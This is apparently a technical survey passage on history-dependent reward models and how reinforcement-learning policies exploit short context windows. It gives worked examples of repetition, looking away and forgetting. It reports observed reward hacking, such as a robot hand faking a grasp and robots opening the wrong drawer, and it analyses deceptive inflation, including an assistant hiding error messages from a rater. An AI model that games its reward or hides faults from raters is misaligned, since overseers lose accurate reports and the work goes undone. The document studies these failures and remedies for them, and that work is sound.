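| Tasks | Reward model | Current state only | With added history |
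|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 37.79 |
| AntMaze | LSTM | 24.29 | 19.96 |
| Locomotion | Preference Transformer | 83.72 | 76.91 |
| Locomotion | LSTM | 70.98 | 51.92 |

This is weak evidence against giving a policy memory, because the only history added was the reward the model had predicted for the previous step, which is a poor record of the past. In the Key task, for example, that reward is 0 all the way to the treasure, whether or not the agent has the key, so it wouldn't help the agent at the fork.

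Kim and colleagues blame the learning algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning. They kept the settings its designers had tuned for Markovian input. A fairer test would give the policy the transformer's summary of the last 100 steps and retune the algorithm.

The ant may also have had little to gain from memory. Its current state already shows its position and whether it has flipped over, which covers most of what the raters had agreed to judge. Early and colleagues, by contrast, designed their tasks so that the state omits essential information.

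### Storing, relabelling and resetting

Many algorithms store single transitions in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it. Early and colleagues could use an ordinary buffer because each stored state included the hidden state and the reward model stayed fixed while the agent trained.

If researchers retrain the reward model while the policy is training, as Kim and colleagues did for the backflip, the stored rewards and hidden states go out of date. A hidden-state value that used to mean "has the key" may now mean something else. The buffer has to keep whole sequences in order so that, after each update, the program can run the new reward model from the start of every episode and replace the rewards and hidden states together.

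Computing rewards for 100,000 stored steps takes 100,000 updates with an LSTM, while a transformer that reads a separate 100-step window for each reward must process 10 million steps. The policy also needs time to adjust to the reward model's new hidden states, which is a reason to give it its own memory if the reward model changes often. That memory needs stored sequences too. When a training batch starts in the middle of an episode, the program can first run the policy over some earlier steps to bring its memory up to date.

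At the start of each episode, Early and colleagues' program resets the LSTM to its learned initial value. Without the reset, if an agent ended one episode with the key, the LSTM's state could still indicate that it had the key at the start of the next, and the reward model would give reward for the treasure immediately. The policy's memory needs a reset at the same time. With a 100-step window, the program must also cut the window at the episode boundary. Otherwise, at step 30, the window would include 70 steps from the previous episode.

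The Preference Transformer can score step 30 with only 30 steps available, since it also produced rewards for short sequences in training. But Kim and colleagues drew their training segments at random from the recordings, so most of those short sequences probably began mid-episode, and the first rewards of an episode may be less reliable.

Blank frames are another option if the reward model was trained with the same kind of padding. Filling the window with copies of the first frame is riskier because it looks like a long pause, which the model may have learned to penalise. If the policy also reads a window, it should handle the first steps the same way the reward model does.

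### Guarantees for learning with memory

Theory offers some guidance on how a policy can learn what to remember. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the memory and the policy together, using only the reward. At each step, the agent draws a new memory state $m_t$ from a distribution $\nu$ that depends on the previous memory state, the previous action and the new observation. It then draws an action from a distribution $\phi$ that depends only on $m_t$. For episodes of $H$ steps, the gradient of the expected return $J$ is

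$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R_{t:H}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\nu_\theta(m_t\mid m_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)+\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(a_t\mid m_t)\big)\right]$$

where $R_{t:H}$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end. The rewards may depend on the whole history. This is REINFORCE with the memory update treated as a second action. If the agent happens to switch its memory bit in the key zone, and later goes straight to the treasure because of that bit, the high return makes both choices more likely.

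Kar and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks towards zero, with a bound proportional to $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes of length $H$, up to logarithmic factors. If episodes are twice as long, the agent needs 128 times as many to keep the same bound. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy. Learning can stall when the memory records nothing and the policy is the best possible one without memory, because a small change to either brings no improvement.

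In five test environments, this method outperformed two that train the memory to predict future observations. One task was to balance a pole using only velocities. The learning curves fluctuated a lot in some tasks, as is usual with REINFORCE. Learned value functions normally reduce such noise, but Kar and colleagues note that nobody knows how to estimate them efficiently when they depend on the entire history. The rewards came from the environments, so the experiments don't show how errors in a learned reward model would affect the method.

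#### Exploration

Learning is much easier if the agent can observe the memory state on which the reward depends. A simple approach is state augmentation, which adds the memory state to what the agent observes, but the agent then has to learn the same behavior separately for each memory state, such as walking without a key and walking with one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) avoids this repetition by learning the environment's transitions once and reusing them for every memory state.

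With 100 positions, four actions and five memory states, and the paper's threshold of 39 trials per combination, the simple approach needs 78,000 trials. The separated approach needs 15,600 trials for the environment and up to 500 observations for the memory's transitions, many of which the agent collects along the way.

In an office grid world with obstacles, the new method needed 24,222 steps to match the optimal policy, while the simple approach needed 272,080. When the memory's transition rule was given in advance, the new method needed 3,125. Trapasso and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps with a clearly suboptimal policy, but the limit holds only if the agent observes the memory state. This is a good argument for giving the policy the reward model's hidden state, though the proof covers exact, finite memory states and not an LSTM's approximate ones.

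Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, prove a similar result for memory states that change partly at random. In their example, a warehouse robot has a 20% chance of finding that its item isn't ready. If the agent knows the reward machine, the main term of its regret doesn't grow with the number of memory states. With a standard algorithm on the combined states, that term grows at least as fast as the square root of the number, a factor of about 7 for 50 memory states. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, give bounds for agents that maximise average reward and start without knowing the machine's transition probabilities.

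Lin and Zhang also show that an agent can explore before it has any reward function and later use the same data for any history-dependent reward. This would suit a reward model that researchers keep retraining. However, the required number of episodes grows with the fifth power of the number of possible observations, which makes the method impractical for camera images. The method also needs a planner that can find a good policy for a history-dependent reward, which is a hard problem.

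Memory doesn't make up for missing feedback. Kausik and colleagues use the example of a combination lock. If the lock has ten digits with ten options each, and reliably clicks after each correct digit, an agent that remembers what worked needs at most 100 tries. If the only feedback comes after the last digit, the agent has 10 billion combinations to search. The researchers prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth with the number of digits.

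## How a policy exploits a short context window

A reward model that reads only the last $k$ frames gives the same score to any two histories that agree on those frames. If a fault leaves no visible trace in later frames, it can therefore lower the agent's reward for at most $k$ steps. If the model deducts at most $c$ per step, the total penalty is at most $kc$. A policy that maximises the learned reward will commit such a fault whenever doing so also gains it more than $kc$ in reward.

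Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any evaluator compresses a rich objective into a score, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, and training pushes the policy towards the easiest ones to produce. They name restricted context windows as one cause of this compression. The result is reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score from the reward model without doing what people wanted. The policy doesn't have to plan this, because training makes any behaviour that raises the score more frequent.

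### Three worked examples

These three cases are illustrations with invented numbers, not experiments. Each episode has 300 steps.

#### Repetition

An agent's task is to pick up a toy duck once. The reward model reads the last 32 frames and gives a reward of 1 for a pick-up if no other pick-up is in the window. The agent picks up the duck at step 1, puts it down, and picks it up again at steps 33, 65, 97 and every 32 steps until step 289. Each time, the previous pick-up has just left the window, so the agent collects a total reward of 10 for a task that should earn 1. Extra pick-ups in between would earn nothing and delay the next reward, so the policy has to space them out. A policy that reads the same 32 frames has enough information to do this.

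#### Looking away

A vase breaks in view of the agent's camera at step 100, and the agent turns the camera away at once. The reward model takes off 1 point for each step at which the broken vase is in its window. A single-frame model takes off 1 point in total, a 32-frame model takes off 32, and a model with the full history takes off 201, for steps 100 to 300. If the agent had kept the pieces in view, all three models would have taken off 201. If rushing past the vase gains the agent 50 points, breaking it raises the agent's total reward under the 32-frame model but lowers it under the full-history model.

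| Window in frames | Payments for repeated pick-ups | Penalty for the vase after looking away |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 | 16 |
| 32 | 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 201 |

Discounting reduces the benefit of a longer window. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for the vase, discounted to step 100, total 27.5 points with a 32-frame window and 86.7 with the full history. With a factor of 0.96, they total 18.2 and 25.0, because the later penalties add little.

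A single fixed penalty applied when the vase breaks would be the same size for any window that shows the break, and the agent couldn't reduce it by turning the camera away afterwards. But an agent that turns the camera away just before the vase breaks avoids any penalty for the break, because no frame shows it.

#### Forgetting

Suppose the reward is the change in a utility, as in the Playhouse. Picking up the duck raises the utility by 1, but after 50 steps the pick-up leaves the model's context window and the utility falls back. Without discounting, the gain and loss cancel. With a discount factor of 0.96, the loss counts for only $0.96^{50}=0.13$, so the agent nets 0.87.

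The agent can then pick up the duck again. Repeating this every 50 steps forever is worth $0.87/(1-0.13)=1$ from the start, which is no more than a model with perfect memory would assign to a single pick-up. The harm is that the agent neglects other tasks. At step 51, another pick-up is again worth 0.87, whereas with perfect memory it would be worth nothing. If the agent has time for only one action, it will pick up the duck again instead of doing a new task that would add 0.5 to the utility.

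An agent without discounting instead does best by saving its good behaviour for the end. Its total reward is the final utility minus the initial one, and the final utility reflects only the last 50 steps. Picking up the duck at step 100 therefore adds nothing to the total, while picking it up at step 260 adds 1. Breaking a vase at step 100 doesn't lower the total either.

Resetting the reward model's memory can reward repetition even without discounting. Suppose a program splits the episode into six chunks of 50 steps, resets the model at the start of each, and computes changes in utility only within chunks. Utility starts at 0 in every chunk, and a pick-up raises it to 1. The drop back to 0 happens between chunks, so it never produces a negative reward, and one pick-up per chunk gives a total reward of 6. With this method, the changes cancel only if each chunk starts at the utility where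 the last one ended, which requires carrying the model's hidden state across the boundary. Computing the change across the reset would also make them cancel, but the agent would then lose a point at a boundary where it did nothing wrong.

### Exploits that researchers have observed

Researchers have observed agents that repeat themselves, stare at objects and block the camera's view. None of these studies shows that a short context window caused the behavior, so the three exploits above remain theoretical.

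#### Atari and Minecraft

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers attribute this to the agent reaching situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. Their reward model also read only four observations, about a quarter of a second, so it couldn't distinguish the hundredth exchange from the first. They didn't test a longer window.

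Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same kind of reward model on nine games. They froze fully trained reward models and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The researchers explain that the models were less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, which let agents exploit badly timed rewards.

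Two of their observations with human raters resemble the repetition example. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. The clips lasted 1.7 seconds, so a rater could easily approve of a movement without knowing that the agent had been making it for minutes.

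*MineDojo* (2022) reports a similar problem in Minecraft with MineCLIP, a model that scores how well 16 frames of video match a text description. An agent rewarded with the raw score at every step could learn to stare at the target object instead of moving closer and using it. Sixteen frames of a cow look much the same whether the agent has been staring for a second or a minute. Rewarding the change in the score worked better for tasks with stationary targets, and it didn't require a longer window.

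*VLM-AR3L* (2026) sets the MineCLIP reward to 0 at the start of an episode, until 16 frames are available. With a sliding window, a fault visible only in the first frame therefore appears in one scored window, while the same fault later in the episode would appear in 16.

#### A hand in front of the camera

In the best-known case of hiding from a rater, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that people judged the hand from a single viewpoint, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The case is similar to the vase example, except that the missing information was depth rather than an earlier event. Longer clips might have exposed the trick if the hand had tried to lift the object, but a second camera would have been a more direct fix.

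#### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful evidence of reward hacking with a video reward model. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using Robometer's success score on eight frames as the reward. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came instead from the simulator's report of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% with the simulator's reward.

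The success rate alone would have hidden this problem, and so would a general accuracy test. Robometer scored the success higher than the failure in 85% of pairs in the general test, but it did so in only 54% of pairs with a wrong-drawer failure, which is little better than chance.

The explanation is that training favours outcomes that score above the policy's current average. Let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. When this penalty is strong, the share $p(c)$ of runs with outcome $c$ changes according to

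$$\frac{d\log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

where both averages are over the initial policy's runs. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs. Most runs achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

A longer context window probably wouldn't solve this, since the eight frames already show which drawer opens. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction meant.

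#### Video generators

Developers also use learned rewards to train world models, which are video generators that predict what a robot's camera will see. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found four kinds of video that scored too well: those that hid defects behind blur or obstructions, hardly moved, simplified the background, or broke the laws of physics. They also tested two video reward models on 60 clips that automatic labels had marked as showing a failure or hiding something essential, and both models gave all 60 a positive reward.

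*CoRe* (2026) measured how much movement a video generator lost when trained against a frozen reward model. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a vision-language model gave high scores to videos that showed wrong paths through a maze because the motion was smooth and looked purposeful.

A video generator controls every pixel, so it can hide a mistake in more ways than an agent that can only move a camera. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about embodied agents than the drawer experiments are.

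#### The missing experiment

The obvious test would be to train the same reward model on the same ratings with windows of 1, 32 and 300 frames, train a policy on each version, and measure the true reward. The tasks should allow repetition and looking away. Gumbsch and colleagues ran a similar experiment, varying the number of frames given to a judge and training robots on its judgments, but their frames were spread over the whole episode. Early and colleagues compared reward models with and without memory, but they gave the agents without a hidden state the true reward, so those experiments don't show how agents exploit a memoryless model.

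### Raters who see only part of what happened

Extending the reward model's window can't correct mistakes that come from the rater. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who sees only part of the world and judges an episode by what probably happened. If $s$ is the full sequence of states, $O(s)$ is what the rater sees, and $G$ is the true return, the rater's judgement is

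$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here $B$ is the rater's belief about which sequences could have produced those observations. A reward model fitted to enough of this rater's comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, and the policy then maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$.

Suppose an agent can take a slow route around a vase, for a return of 6, or rush past it out of the rater's sight and break it, for a return of −10. Rushing past without breaking it would return 10. A rater who sees the agent arrive early and believes there is a 10% chance that the vase broke gives the episode $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$. Since this is more than 6, the policy learns to rush. It would take the slow route only if the rater thought the chance of a broken vase was above 20%.

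In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the trained policy has a higher judged return than the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates its return by more on average. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when the rater is suspicious. Suppose a skilled agent can rush past a vase safely for a return of 10, but the rater assumes a 50% chance that the vase broke and judges the episode at 0. If the agent stops to show the intact vase, which lowers its return by 3, the judged return rises to 7. The true return falls from 10 to 7, although the rater is better informed.

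They prove that if a policy is best by the rater's judgement but not in truth, it must show at least one of these failures relative to a policy that is best in truth but not by the rater's judgement. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates an episode, so that $E^+-E^-=G_{\text{obs}}-G$. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the average of $G$. The average of $E^+-E^-$ must therefore rise, so overestimates grow or underestimates shrink on average. This argument doesn't depend on human beliefs, so it also applies to the total score from a reward model that reads 32 frames.

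#### Allowing for what the rater believed

A designer who knows what raters believe can include those beliefs in the training formula. Lang and colleagues tested this in small simulations of an assistant that installs software while a simulated rater reads the log. The assistant could hide error messages, which produced deceptive inflation, or print long success messages that the rater found annoying, which produced overjustification. In four settings, ordinary training chose the wrong action. Including the rater's belief corrected the choice in three of them, but the researchers attributed one of those three to luck because the feedback didn't fully determine the return.

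The vase example shows how that can happen. If raters never see the vase after the agent passes it, a judgement of 8 fixes only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Values of 10 for an intact vase and −10 for a broken one fit the judgement, but so do values of 8 for both, which would make the vase irrelevant. This ambiguity is more serious than the one in recurrent reward models, where different step rewards added up to the same return, because here the returns differ and the best policy can differ too.

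Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assign values to features of an episode instead of to complete sequences of states. Let $a$ be the value of arriving early and $b$ the value of a broken vase. The hidden case gives $a+0.1b=8$. If raters also score an episode in which they see the vase break, their score gives $a+b=-10$. Solving the two equations gives $a=10$ and $b=-20$, so the designer can recover the penalty for damage that the raters didn't see.

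The calculation depends on the designer's assumption of 10%. If the designer assumes 20%, the same judgements give $a=12.5$ and $b=-22.5$. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return if the feedback leaves no ambiguity. Real raters' beliefs are still hard to measure, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal to derive them from large pretrained models. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a related setting in which a person and an AI assistant both act and each sees only part of the state.

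### Remedies

#### Longer memory

A window that covers the whole episode removes the basic problem, because the model can then distinguish the first pick-up from the tenth. A recurrent memory does this with less computation, but a policy can exploit it too. In Early and colleagues' Key task, the hidden state drifted from "no key" to "key" while the agent waited on the treasure.

Memory allows a reward model to give the right score but doesn't guarantee that it will. If every training episode contains only one pick-up, a full-history model has no data showing that a second one is worthless. Spreading a fixed number of frames over a longer period also leaves gaps between them, so the model can miss a pick-up.

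#### Paying only for new progress

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) keeps track of the highest MineCLIP score in the episode and gives its Minecraft agent a MineCLIP reward only when the score exceeds that maximum. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses the same idea for fighting, rewarding the agent for approaching a target only when it gets closer than ever before. Under such a rule, an agent that repeats the same pick-up receives the reward only once.

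This takes little compute and blocks the simplest loops, but it never penalises a fault, so the agent loses no reward for breaking the vase. It also doesn't suit tasks in which the agent must do something twice or keep doing it. *RL-GPT* needed a different distance reward for mining, where the agent has to stay near a block. The policy should also receive the record so far as an input.

Rewarding changes in the score, as *MineDojo* does, removes the policy's incentive to stare at a high-scoring view and can penalise faults. But if the reward model has a short context window, the policy can still exploit its forgetting.

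#### Checking the whole episode

A second model can review the episode after it ends and cancel undeserved rewards. Li and colleagues built a reward system like this for video generators. It first describes 32 frames without knowing the task, so that the instruction can't influence the description. It separately lists what the task requires, looks again at doubtful frames, and uses motion tracking as further evidence. A fixed rule then sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows a failure or something essential isn't visible.

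This rule reduced the number of bad clips that received a positive reward from 48 of 60 to 0 with one underlying model, and from 51 to 3 with another. Of 20 clips with real progress, the complete system wrongly gave zero reward to none with the first model and to one with the second. The researchers had used the same clips to develop the system, so it would probably make more mistakes on new ones.

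Giving zero reward for anything unseen discourages an agent from looking away, but it also punishes an honest agent whose camera happened to point elsewhere. It encourages overjustification too, since the agent has to spend time displaying the vase. A single judgment at the end also slows learning, as in Bleeding Edge.

#### A view that the agent doesn't control

In simulation, a designer can create new images for the reward model after the run. Luo and colleagues copied the final state, moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. In the new images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. Training on Robometer's scores for these images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In a cube-stacking task, training on the original images raised the share of wrong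 stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the new images reduced it to zero.

In the vase example, a designer would leave the damage in place and render the room from a fixed camera. A real robot needs a second physical camera, and neither solution helps when a past event leaves no trace.

#### Fresh labels

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When raters kept judging new clips during training, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. This is good evidence for collecting fresh labels in general, but it may not apply to exploits that depend on the context window.

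A rater who watches a 1.7-second clip of the agent with the duck sees one harmless pick-up. If the rater instead watches the whole episode and objects to the nine repeats, the 32-frame model still can't score them lower than the first pick-up, because the first and tenth look the same within 32 frames. Further training can only lower the reward for both. Fresh labels therefore need long clips and a model that reads enough history to use them. A model with a long memory needs fresh labels just as much, because the policy will keep producing histories that weren't in the original data.

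#### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation of the wrong-drawer failures into a test. A designer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes, and compares the reward model's average score for each kind of failure with its average score for the runs that failure could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The test took 120 to 512 runs, while training a policy once took 5,040.

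The same test could detect a repetition exploit if the initial policy sometimes picks up the duck twice, but it can't detect behaviour that the policy learns only during training. Weaker training isn't a solution either, because wrong-drawer failures in the drawer task increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

### The cost of a longer window

A longer history gives the model more irrelevant details that happen to match the labels. Suppose a designer has 100 comparisons and describes each frame by 1,000 yes-or-no features, none related to the preferences. Each feature has about a 0.004% chance of correctly predicting at least 70 of the 100 choices. With 32 frames there are 32,000 features, so on average about one will do this well. With 300 frames, about 12 will. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the lucky features will tend to come in clusters, but this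 doesn't change the average.

A policy can also exploit accidental cues in the observation history. If the preferred episodes in the training data usually began with a left turn, a full-history model may give higher rewards throughout any episode that begins with one. A 32-frame model would stop doing so once the turn was more than 32 frames old. Elapsed time is a more likely cue, and an agent could exploit it by waiting.

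Experiments with robot policies suggest that a moderate history length can work best. *WorldToken* (2026) trained separate policies with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps of context. The error in predicting the demonstrated actions kept falling up to 10 steps, but the robots succeeded most often with 5. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) describes earlier work that disagrees on the value of history. In one study, a recurrent policy adapted better to the physics of a new system. In another, researchers compared policies with and without history and chose the one without. These results concern policies, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

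Learning can also become much harder for the policy. Kausik and colleagues show that if an algorithm treats the entire history as the state, one term in its regret can grow exponentially with episode length. That term grows only polynomially for an algorithm that learns the visible world's transitions separately from the history-dependent reward.

For many tasks, it may be better to combine a short window with a few explicit facts about the episode, such as how many times the agent has picked up the duck and whether the vase is broken. The reward model then has few accidental cues to learn from, and the policy can receive the same facts as input. As with a reward machine, somebody has to choose these facts and detect them reliably.
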